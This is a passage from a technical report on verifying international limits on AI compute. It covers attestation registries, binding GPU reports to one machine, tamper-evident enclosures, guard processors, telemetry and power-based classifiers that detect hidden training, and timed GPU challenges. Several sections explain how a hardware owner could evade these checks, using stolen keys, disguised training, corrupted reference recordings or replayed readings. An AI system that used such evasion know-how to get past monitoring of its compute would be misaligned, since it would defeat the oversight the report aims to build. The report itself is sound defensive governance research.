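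After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began building a shared list of this kind, maintained by the Proof of Cloud Alliance. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, describes a public registry that matches each server's hardware identity to the facility that houses it. Members can add entries but not change old ones, and several members must sign each entry.

According to the essay from Ritual, only the lowest of three planned levels was operating in the first half of 2026. At that level, people confirm in person that a provider controls a particular machine. The other two would add cryptographic evidence and continuous monitoring. The public could not yet query the registry, and the essay expresses doubt that checking processors one by one can scale. Poor scaling is a serious problem for a network that anyone can join, but an AI inspectorate would have an easier task because it would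 deal with fewer sites and have to count the chips anyway.

Intel is developing a signed statement, for a similar purpose, that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the statement, which refers to an identifier already in Intel's attestation reports. *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel) announced the first version of a tool that extracts these identifiers. The essay's author knew of no equivalent for AMD.

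A verifier already knows who owns the machines and distrusts that owner. But the draft allows someone other than the owner to sign, so an inspectorate could examine and seal each server, then issue the statements itself. It would have to choose short validity periods, because the statements have no built-in means of revocation and Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default. Extracting a key with the TEE.fail equipment takes about 15 minutes, according to the essay.

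A list of approved servers fails if the prover has stolen a key from one of them, perhaps before the first inspection. The essay describes a partial remedy for Intel servers. A factory reset of SGX gives the machine a new identity, and statements about the old identity no longer apply. Inspectors could watch the reset, register the new identity and seal the server immediately. The list would then be reliable only if the seals are.

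### Binding the reports to one machine

The TEE.fail team could present a GPU in another computer as its own because nothing reliable tied the GPU's report to the machine that presented it. A combined report could provide that link:

1. The verifier opens an encrypted connection and sends a nonce, *n*.
2. Approved software in the confidential virtual machine obtains a report, *G*, from the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted link. The report contains *n*.
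3. The software obtains a signed statement, *T*, from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that records what the machine started.
4. It computes a hash, *d* = H(*n*, *s*, *G*, *T*), where *s* is a value derived from the secret keys of the verifier's connection.
5. The processor signs the virtual machine's measurements, *m*, together with *d*, which gives Sign*ₖ*(*m*, *d*).

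An Intel report has a 64-byte field in which *d* would fit. The verifier recomputes *d* and rejects the report if any part differs.

Suppose a prover runs an unprotected program and wants to present a GPU report from another computer. It needs a signature that covers both that report and the measurements of approved software. A genuine processor signs those measurements only if the approved software is running, and that software includes only the report of a GPU it has authenticated itself. Relaying the evidence to another connection also fails, because *s* would be different.

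If the signing key *k* has leaked, the prover can defeat all of this by copying the approved measurements, putting the borrowed GPU report into *d* and signing the result. Every value will match, and the verifier has only the processor's signature as evidence that approved software assembled them.

*Proof of Cloud*, an academic paper with the same name as the alliance, describes a protocol that reduces the dependence on one key. The protocol relies on both the processor's maker and the data-centre operator, which certifies the TPMs. The processor's report and the TPM's statement contain overlapping measurements of how the virtual machine started, so a report from one machine should not match a statement from another. A prototype for Intel TDX on Google Cloud added little overhead. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet record the post-launch measurements that the protocol needs.

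A forger would then need a valid TPM statement as well as Intel's key. But the protocol relies on the data-centre operator to certify TPMs, so an operator who is the suspect can certify any TPM. An inspectorate could issue the certificates instead, though it would still have to protect the TPMs from the operator.

Hardware makers could also pair components. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes parts that compare identifiers and work only in approved combinations. A prover would then have to defeat the pairing to use a registered GPU in an unregistered server.

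### What current processors and links can add

The optional memory integrity mode that Intel recommends against attacks such as Battering RAM is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, so operators of older servers would have to replace them. In simplified form, the processor stores a tag with each encrypted block:

*t* = MAC*ₖ*(*a*, *c*),

where *a* is the address, *c* is the ciphertext and MAC is a function that only a holder of the key can compute. If an attacker alters the block or substitutes one from another address, the tag no longer matches.

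The tag does not hide anything, so WireTap and TEE.fail would still work. An old block still matches its old tag, so the mode does not provide general protection against replay. Intel says TDX helps against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory.

The direct encrypted links that NVIDIA plans for Blackwell should stop the host from watching or disturbing commands in the staging buffer, but they would not protect the processor's main memory, where the probes operate.

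Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a rough estimate of what encryption costs. They assume 75 operations per byte and compare the total with an H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. For a link that carries *B* bytes per second, the share of the chip's computing power is

*B* × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

This gives about 0.5% for the 128 GB per second between the GPU and the rest of the server, 3% for the 900 GB per second between GPUs, and 11% for the 3 TB per second between the GPU and its own memory. Dedicated circuits might do the work more efficiently, but the estimate still suggests why protecting the links is easier than encrypting the GPU's memory.

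### Memory encryption that needs new silicon

Stopping the probes inside the processor would take the two protections that Intel's early PC enclaves had: randomised encryption against WireTap and TEE.fail, and replay protection against DDRop. No microcode update can add them to current servers. (Microcode is low-level code that a vendor can update inside a processor.)

The difficulty is scaling to large memories. If the processor keeps an 8-byte version record for each 64-byte block, a server with 1 TB of protected memory needs about 125 GB for the records. Chuang and colleagues say that combining large memories with the older guarantees needs further research. A successful design might still reveal which addresses the processor uses, as the PC enclaves did.

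A new design also takes years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a new security circuit to all leading accelerators would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when they wrote, the change would be complete between late 2028 and early 2033. Server processors may follow a different schedule, but a regime that begins soon will have to work with existing memory encryption.

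The essay from Ritual describes a more ambitious project, the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to build open hardware that users could trust without relying on Intel, AMD or a cloud operator. One part is a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. That chip alone is a four-year programme.

### Sealing the machine

The probes need access to the wires between the processor and its memory, so a barrier around those wires would help even on current servers. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if it lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, and tamper-respondent if it reacts automatically, for example by deleting the machine's keys.

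Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying how a prover has used its chips, because opening many machines would probably leave traces. Tamper evidence alone can't guarantee how the chips will be used in future, because a prover that no longer cares about discovery could break the seals and use the chips freely, unless the enclosure disables them first.

Seals, locks and cameras are the closest to being ready. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting them to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that they could be deployed within 1 to 3 years. Some methods come from nuclear inspections, and most data centres already have cameras. Attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, so a verifier should not rely on any single seal.

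Seals work much better when combined with a list of approved chips. Suppose a cluster has 1,250 servers and the prover has opened 125 of them. An inspector who examines 50 servers at random has only about a 0.5% chance of missing all the opened ones. If the prover can reseal half of the opened servers without a trace, that chance rises to about 7%.

A prover who opens only five servers would escape the same inspection about 80% of the time. But if the verifier accepts each registered identity for only one server, five stolen keys can cover only 40 accelerators. To hide a large project, the prover would have to open many servers, and the inspector would probably find some of them. This reasoning does not apply to secrets that many enclaves share, such as test questions, because one opened server might reveal them.

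Tamper-respondent enclosures are further from being ready. Sensors could monitor a conductive mesh in the walls or detect changes in radio waves inside the box. Another design derives a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so opening it destroys the key even when the power is off. Deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this design with active sensors.

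Heat is one obstacle to enclosing accelerators. A B200 can give off 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that removes this heat has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research deals with smart cards and other low-power chips. False alarms are another problem. If each of 10,000 accelerators had its own enclosure and each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have almost three a day, which would be unacceptable if every alarm destroyed a chip.

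Designers also have to choose how much to enclose. A box around a whole rack is easier to build than one around each chip, but every repair means opening it, and a single break-in exposes many accelerators. A box of any size has to contain the server's processor and main memory if the verifier relies on that processor's attestation. If only the GPU were sealed, an attacker could still reach the memory wires that TEE.fail used.

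The best existing enclosures protect small security modules. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably compromise the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

### A separate guard processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to the same enclosure as the AI chip. It would sit between the chip and the outside world and have access to all data and instructions passing in either direction. It could check compliance with an agreed rule on the spot and sign the result, so the prover wouldn't have to show its model or data to the verifier.

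The approach addresses one of the main reasons TEEs keep breaking, which is that their trusted computing base is large and secret. A guard processor can be small and simple, and its designers can publish the plans. Inspectors could then compare them with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guards from different manufacturers and accepting the majority's answer. Because the guard would have its own key and its own access to the data, the verifier would depend less on attestation keys from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

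For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guard in the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Operators can replace this part, and the data for large training runs have to pass through it. A guard there cannot directly monitor what happens inside the GPU, so it would also read samples of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's protected mode currently blocks other makers' devices from reading that memory, so NVIDIA might have to change the mode.

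*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these modules as "conceptual". But Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the main projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. They put the budget at $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of a large AI cluster, so money is probably a lesser obstacle than getting chip makers and data-centre operators to cooperate.

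### Telemetry that a verifier could believe

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program trained to distinguish AI training from other work using readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report. It was right 98.2% of the time overall, but this result depends on the readings being genuine. A customer who rents a GPU does not control the host, so the cloud provider can collect the readings itself. An owner controls all the software and could alter the readings at several points. Rahman and Tajdari therefore set three requirements.

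The path from the sensor to the monitoring software has to resist tampering, or the prover can alter the driver to return false values. Protected firmware on the GPU could supply the readings instead.

The readings also have to be signed together with a nonce from the verifier, using a key held in hardware. Otherwise the prover could substitute readings from a permitted job or replay an old recording.

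Finally, the verifier needs attestation of the monitoring software, including the trained classifier. Without it, a prover could install a version that labels every job as permitted.

O'Gara and colleagues point out a related weakness: users can reset ordinary performance counters. They propose secure meters that users cannot reset, and counters that keep their values when the power is off. A signature protects a reading only after the chip has signed it, so if the prover tampers with the sensor, the chip will put a valid signature on a false number. The sensor therefore belongs inside the sealed enclosure.

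If a guard processor signed the telemetry with its own key, a prover who had stolen the GPU's attestation key could not use that stolen key to forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari leave building the hardware to others, so for now a verifier cannot trust an owner's telemetry without checking it.

The table matches each measure to the failures it addresses.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What remains | Readiness |
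|---|---|---|---|
| Current firmware, with strict version and revocation checks | Flaws that vendors have fixed, such as Fabricked | Unknown flaws and memory probes | Available now |
| Lists of approved chips | Reports signed with a key from an unlisted server | Keys stolen from listed servers | In early use |
| Binding the processor, GPU, connection and machine | Borrowed GPU reports and relayed connections | A leaked signing key defeats it | Prototypes of some parts |
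| Intel's memory integrity mode | Altered or redirected memory | Passive reading and some replay | Available on recent Xeon processors |
| Direct encrypted links to the GPU | Exposed commands and gaps in software encryption | Attacks on the processor's memory | Hardware in Blackwell; early software support |
| Randomised, replay-protected memory encryption | Pattern matching and restored old data | Visible memory addresses, in the older design | Needs research and new processors |
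| Tamper-evident enclosures | Unnoticed physical access to many machines | A few skilled break-ins | 1 to 3 years, according to Petrie and Aarne |
| Tamper-respondent enclosures | Key theft and use of the chips after a break-in | State attackers and false alarms | Sold for small modules, not yet adapted to AI servers |
| Guard processors | Dependence on the chip makers' attestation keys | Flaws in the guard or its enclosure | Conceptual; under two years for one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
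| Tamper-resistant, signed telemetry with attested software | False or replayed readings and altered monitoring software | Tampering with the sensor itself | Needs hardware support |

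## What can power measurements show about a chip's work?

The power a GPU draws depends on how much arithmetic it does and how much data it moves. A prover with a stolen attestation key can forge a report, but the key does not change the GPU's power draw. Power could therefore serve as a corroborating signal, a measurement that bears on the same claim as an attestation report but does not depend on the enclave. Baker and colleagues suggest using it to distinguish the development of AI models from their deployment, but researchers have mostly tried to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model, for instance to answer users).

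### Why training uses more energy per token

To process a token, a language model performs a forward pass, which takes about two operations for each of its parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic. For a model with *N* parameters, the cost per token is roughly

inference: 2*N*, training: 2*N* + 4*N* = 6*N*.

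A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to process a token and 420 billion to train on it. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as only processing them. A prover can spread this energy over a longer period or train less, but cannot update the model in the usual way without the backward pass.

Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, but this difference helps a verifier only if it knows the number of tokens. Otherwise, a prover could train on one million tokens and explain the extra energy by claiming to serve more users, since inference on three million tokens uses about as much energy. The factor of three is also approximate, because the energy used per operation varies.

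A snapshot of the chip's activity also doesn't settle whether it is training a model or only running one. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 settings for running models without training them, and measured how many operations the chip performed per byte moved. In 101 of them, this ratio fell within the range they had measured for training.

Patterns over time are more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips switch together between computing and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference is less regular because users' requests arrive at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements in cloud data centres, where training peaks came within about 3% of the maximum rated power, while inference left about 21% of that power unused.

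### A classifier based on the chip's own readings

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves, sampled once a second. These cover power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory are, and the data flowing each way between the GPU and the rest of the server. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models from four generations. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

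The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each of its 400 trees asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings. With windows of 30 seconds, it achieved:

- **Accuracy of 98.2%:** the share of all windows that it labelled correctly.
- **Recall of 98.9%:** the share of training windows that it flagged.
- **Precision of 97.4%:** the share of flagged windows that really were training.
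- **A false-positive rate of 3.06%:** the share of other windows that it flagged by mistake.

Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. When the team trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it still labelled at least 99.4% of undisguised work correctly.

The 1,404 runs included 421 in which the team had disguised training as something else. To see how the classifier would handle a new disguise, the team repeatedly trained it without one type of disguise and then tested it on that type. The classifier labelled 95.2% of these cases correctly on average, and at least 99.6% when the disguised training ran on several GPUs. But it detected only 43 to 87% of training when the disguise was new to it and the disguise's designers had studied how an earlier version of the classifier worked. A regime would therefore have to keep its classifier secret or assume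 that the prover has a copy.

The multi-GPU result matters most for large-scale training, which no single GPU can do. However, the largest test used eight GPUs in one server, and the team did not try disguising the work by rewriting the GPU's low-level programs.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even with 98.2% accuracy, most of the classifier's alarms would be false if forbidden training is rare. If 1 window in 1,000 contains training, then 100 of every 100,000 windows do, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 99,900, or about 3,057, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct.

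In general, if a share *p* of windows contains training, the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the probability that an alarm is correct is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The study's precision was much higher because well over half of its runs were training. On 10,000 accelerators monitored in consecutive 30-second windows, the same false-positive rate would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day if none were training.

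Measuring a job over several windows can reduce the number of false alarms. If errors were independent, an ordinary job would trigger three alarms in a row about 0.003% of the time, while a training job would do so 97% of the time. There would be about 34 true alarms for each false one.

But the errors are probably not independent. An inference job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it for as long as it runs, and a disguise that works continuously will pass many windows in a row. Checking more windows removes random errors but leaves these systematic ones. To reduce systematic false alarms, the verifier could investigate an unusual job once and add it to the classifier's examples of permitted work.

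*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on one H200. The monitor raised an alarm only when several windows close together looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate for busy chips is uncertain, because the GPU was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

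### Meters that the verifier owns

A verifier can avoid forged or replayed telemetry by using its own meter, provided the prover cannot tamper with it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognize during the brief phase when the chip updates the model's parameters and draws less power than in the rest of the step. The probe took millions of samples a second, but accuracy hardly changed when the team kept only one sample in 256, so slower, cheaper sensors might be enough.

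The team also recorded disguised training. For the hardest disguise, a classifier that had seen only the other disguises detected 48 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule designed with that disguise in mind raised this to at least 98%, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier would detect a new disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. A prover that can't forge readings has to change the work itself, which is expensive in a large training run.

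Kimpson's monitor learns only from recordings of the work the operator has declared and flags anything that looks different, so the verifier does not need to predict how a prover might disguise training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, disguised or not.

The monitor's weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier must make on the prover's machine. If the prover secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and then raise no alarm. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson included the idle chip in the recordings that set the alarm threshold, but not in those that taught the monitor what permitted work looks like. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

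Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days, because a monitor using references from a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The verifier should also run known training periodically to confirm that the monitor still flags it. This check can miss a partly corrupted reference unless the test closely resembles what a prover might hide.

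An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions, not directly to an accusation. An operator with a few stable jobs could manage the reference recordings the monitor needs, but a cloud provider whose customers run new programs every day would need far more of them. Kimpson tested only one small model.

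### Comparing the chip's readings with a meter

A verifier with both sources can check whether the chip's readings agree with the meter. Rahman and Tajdari provide the basis for such a check, although they did not test forged readings. They ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer with one GPU and collected 13,571 pairs of readings, one from the GPU and one from a meter at the wall socket. For ordinary workloads, the relationship was roughly

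wall power = 0.97 × GPU power + 76 watts.

The 76 watts cover the rest of the computer. The typical error was 38 watts.

Suppose a GPU reports 100 watts, as a nearly idle one might. The wall meter should then show about 173 watts. If the meter shows 400 watts, the difference is about six times the typical error, so either the GPU's reading is false or something else in the computer is drawing the extra power.

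In the study, some of the disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, which raised the power drawn outside the GPU from about 70 or 80 watts to between 180 and 230. The GPU's readings did not include this extra power, but the wall meter's did. Comparing the two can therefore expose some disguises as well as forgeries.

It would not catch every forgery. A prover could replay readings from a permitted job that has about the same average power as the forbidden one. Detecting this requires a meter fast enough to record the rises and falls in power as well as the average. A prover could also understate the power slightly and stay within the normal error.

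Normal measurement error matters more when one meter covers a whole building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If the building's meter is accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 1.3 megawatts, or the draw of about 1,000 of those GPUs. Cooling and other equipment add further variation. Meters on individual racks would reduce the uncertainty, but the verifier would have to install and guard many more meters.

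### What slow meters lose

A building's meter combines the power of many chips and may average it over time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether the rhythm of training would still be detectable. They used simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility.

The rhythm varies because each step waits for the slowest chip, and chips speed up and slow down. The team therefore adapted a method from sonar. The method divides a five-minute recording into short, overlapping frames, measures the strength of each possible rhythm in every frame, and looks for a strong one that changes only gradually. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted substantially.

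To capture the rhythm, the meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would reduce the signal about a hundredfold. A billing meter that records one total every 15 minutes would miss the rhythm completely and show only how much energy the building used.

Longer observation made disguised training much easier to detect. The strongest disguise escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. A verifier looking for a run that lasts months can wait a day. In small experiments, training with this disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to achieve the same result.

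Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector. They also assume that no large battery or other energy store evens out the load before it reaches the meter. Data-centre operators have a legitimate reason to install such a store, because the swings in a large training run's power draw strain the electricity grid. If they install one, the verifier would need its meter between the store and the accelerators.

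### How much hidden computing power readings can exclude

Many proposed rules limit the amount of computing that goes into a model. A verifier might hope to calculate this from energy. If a chip uses energy *E*, of which *E*₀ is overhead such as idle power, and each operation costs *r*, the number of operations is

*C* = (*E* − *E*₀) / *r*.

But *r* varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that A100 GPUs used from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference comes from the number format, since short numbers take less energy to multiply than long ones. The values being multiplied can also change the energy used by a factor of almost two, because they determine how many of the chip's transistors switch. One kilowatt-hour of computing energy could therefore power from about 0.18 to 4.6 quintillion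 operations.

The team then calculated how much hidden work could be consistent with a power reading, as a share of the chip's capacity. They assumed a perfect meter and a verifier who has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in its declared format. The upper limit was 1.16, which is above 1 because the team measured capacity in the declared format and hidden work might use a faster one. This limit combines worst cases that may never occur together, but in a test the team hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity without using more total energy than an honest run.

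The verifier can lower the limit by learning or assuming more. Each row of the table includes the conditions above it.

| What the verifier adds | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power readings and a confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on the verifier's own hardware | 0.34 |
| An assumption that hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the neural-network parts the team tested | 0.071 |
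| An assumption that the chip was never in a cold idle state | 0.059 |

The second row also assumes that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of independently observing it is ready for use. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work barely helps and the limit stays at about 1. The third row depends on the prover's intent, which no meter can measure.

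If these shares carried over to a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a share of 0.41 would equal the work of 4,100 chips, and 0.059 the work of 590. Only the first would count as large-scale under the definition of Baker and colleagues. The team has not extended its calculation to clusters, where the prover could also choose how to divide the work among chips.

The limit falls to zero if the declared work fully occupies the chip, because hidden work also needs time to run. Power readings are therefore more useful when the verifier can independently confirm how busy the declared work kept the machines.

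### Checking a program against a reference trace

Power classifiers distinguish broad types of work. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to check more specifically whether a GPU program ran as intended. Instead of electrical power, their system uses the GPU's performance counters, which count events such as instructions and memory accesses.

The system first records a program running correctly. It divides the recording into short segments, with markers between them, and later compares each new run with the reference segment by segment. This copes better with normal variation than comparing the whole run at once. In tests on two GPU models, the detection and false-alarm rates were, on average:

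- 96% and 9% for attacks that redirected a program to the attacker's code
- 95% and 2% for attacks that skipped parts of a neural network
- 100% and 4% for Rowhammer attacks
- 100% and 4% for attacks that slowed the program down

Many false alarms came from very short programs because the counters supplied too few readings for them. Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a version that is built into the GPU. This version takes readings more often and slows programs by 4.6% on average.

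This would give a verifier useful evidence that the chip had run the approved program, which a start-up measurement cannot provide. But the study assumes a remote attacker who cannot tamper with the counters, whereas a prover controls the whole machine. NVIDIA's protected mode also disables performance counters, so the software version would not work on a protected GPU. Measuring electrical power from outside would avoid both problems, but earlier checks of this kind worked mainly on simple processors in controlled conditions. A GPU runs thousands of operations at once, and their effects on the current overlap.

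### What power cannot reveal

Power readings reveal very little about the content of a chip's work. They can identify a known model, but not a new one, the data it is learning from, or the customer using it. In Kimpson's tests, the monitor flagged a run that discarded every update just as it flagged ordinary training, so an alarm does not show that a model was trained.

The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that their signatures may become more alike as the two kinds of work converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and then learns from the best ones. Much of that computing is inference, although its purpose is training.

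These limits matter most when a prover has stolen attestation keys. If the prover signs certificates for inference while the chips are training, a trusted power meter has a good chance of detecting the false claim. But if the prover declares a permitted training run and carries out a forbidden one of the same size on the same chips, the two could look almost identical in the power data. The verifier would then need a test that depends on the particular model or program the chips are running.

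## What can timed challenges show?

Besides measuring a chip's power use, a verifier can give the chip a task and time the answer. If the task is large and unpredictable, only a chip with free capacity, or with certain data already in its fast memory, can answer correctly in time. A stolen attestation key does not help a prover pass, because it does not make a busy chip faster. These tests can limit the capacity a prover has left for undeclared work, but they do not reveal which model a chip is training.

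Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built four tests of this kind in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. In the hardest case they consider, the verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU. The verifier sends a fresh random number, starts a clock, and checks the answer and how long it took. The random number stops the prover from preparing answers in advance.

| Test | What it loads | How the verifier checks the answer | Cost to the operator | Detection speed |
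|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | General-purpose cores and memory | Recomputes one hash | High, because it runs continuously | Slow; needs many rounds |
| Sequential delay function | General-purpose cores | Checks a short proof | Moderate, but also continuous | Medium |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic | Tests the result with random vectors | High, because it runs continuously | Slow; needs many rounds |
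| Memory residency | GPU memory | Recomputes a hash from its own copy of the data | Little power, but much of the memory | Almost immediate |

### Puzzles that use up spare capacity

In a hash puzzle, the GPU has to find an input *x* for which

H(*s*, *x*) < target,

where *s* is the verifier's random number and H is a hash function. The only practical method is to try one input after another. If the GPU tries *R* inputs per second and each succeeds with probability *p*, a solution takes 1/(*Rp*) seconds on average. A competing program that takes half the GPU's capacity would roughly double that time. Monfared and colleagues chose a hash function that needs a lot of memory, so that ordinary processors and purpose-built chips have little advantage.

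This test is slow because the time needed to solve a puzzle varies by chance. Solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Averaging over *n* puzzles reduces the relative spread to 1/√*n*, which is 22% for 20 puzzles and 5% for 400. A verifier could therefore notice within about 20 puzzles that a prover had diverted half of a GPU, but would need several hundred to notice that it had diverted a tenth.

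The team ran the puzzles on a T4, an older data-centre GPU, both alone and alongside each of two language models. A small model that used about 2 GB of memory delayed the solutions moderately, and a larger one that used about 9 GB delayed them more.

A sequential delay function removes most of the luck. The GPU starts with a number *g* and squares it *T* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*:

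*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*.

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot shorten the chain. The verifier does not have to repeat the work. For a prime number *q* that the prover cannot choose freely, write 2^*T* = *aq* + *r*, where *r* is the remainder. The GPU returns *π* = *g*^*a* as a proof, and the verifier checks that

*π*^*q* × *g*^*r* = *y* (mod *N*).

For example, if *T* = 3 and *q* = 3, then 2³ = 8 = 2 × 3 + 2. The GPU returns *g*², and the verifier computes (*g*²)³ × *g*² = *g*⁸, which is the result of squaring *g* three times. The check stays short even for the roughly one million squarings used in the experiments. *N* is the product of two secret primes, and the verifier must keep them from the prover because anyone who knows them can compute the result without doing all the squarings.

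One chain would use very little of a GPU, so the team ran 128 or 256 at once. The chains' solution times varied much less than the hash puzzles' times. On the T4, competing language models again shifted the times, by amounts that depended on how heavily each model used the general-purpose cores. A model that runs almost entirely on tensor cores should disturb this test less.

Matrix multiplication tests the tensor cores directly. It accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in language models, according to studies that Monfared and colleagues cite. The GPU derives two large matrices, *A* and *B*, from the random number and computes their product, *C*. It repeats this with new matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target.

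To check *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *v* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. A wrong product passes one round at most half the time, so it passes five rounds at most 1 time in 32. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations, while five rounds of checking take about 30*n*². The team used *n* = 32,768 on an H100, and at that size the check needs about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

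However, the verifier needs the whole product for this check. The product has more than a billion entries, or about 4 GB at four bytes each, which is a lot to send over a network for every test. Rounding also causes small mismatches in honest answers, so the verifier has to allow a tolerance or require exact integer arithmetic. In the experiments, larger language models delayed the H100's answers more, which would be expected if the model and the challenge compete for the same circuits.

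Monfared and colleagues also measured the tests' overhead over ten minutes while a language model was running. All three continuous tests increased the GPU's power draw and used memory, and the hash and delay tests noticeably slowed the model.

Because of this overhead, the puzzles suit chips that a prover has declared idle better. A verifier could require such a chip to solve puzzles at 90% of its maximum rate, leaving about a tenth of its capacity for hidden work. Keeping 10,000 H100s busy this way could draw up to 13 megawatts, based on the earlier estimate of 130 megawatts for 100,000. If the chips will be idle for weeks, switching them off and watching a trusted meter would be cheaper.

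### Data that has to stay in memory

A GPU runs a language model quickly only if the model's weights are in its own memory. The residency test fills part of that memory with a block of random data, which the prover cannot compress. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart in the experiments, the verifier sends a random number. The GPU must then compute a hash by reading the block in an unpredictable order. If the prover has moved the block to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it from the server's main memory over a much slower link.

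Suppose the block is 10 GB. An H100 reads its own memory at about 3.35 TB per second, and the link to the host carries about 64 GB per second. Reading the whole block once takes

own memory: 10 / 3,350 seconds ≈ 3 milliseconds

main memory: 10 / 64 seconds ≈ 156 milliseconds.

If the network delay between the verifier and the chip varies by 10 milliseconds, one test should be enough to detect the 153-millisecond gap, which is about 15 times as large. A prover that moves only 0.65 GB of the block adds 10 milliseconds, so the verifier would need repeated tests to distinguish that delay from ordinary network variation.

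In 550 tests on an H100 with a 60 GB block, the gap was more than 350 milliseconds. By the calculation above, reading all 60 GB once would give a gap of about 920 milliseconds, so each test may have read only part of the block. The two cases were still easy to distinguish when the team ran the test remotely, and when the GPU had accessed the data beforehand to speed up the answer. The team also ran the test alongside several language models. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, did not fit in the GPU's memory with the block, so part of the block moved to main memory and the answers were visibly slower than with the smaller models.

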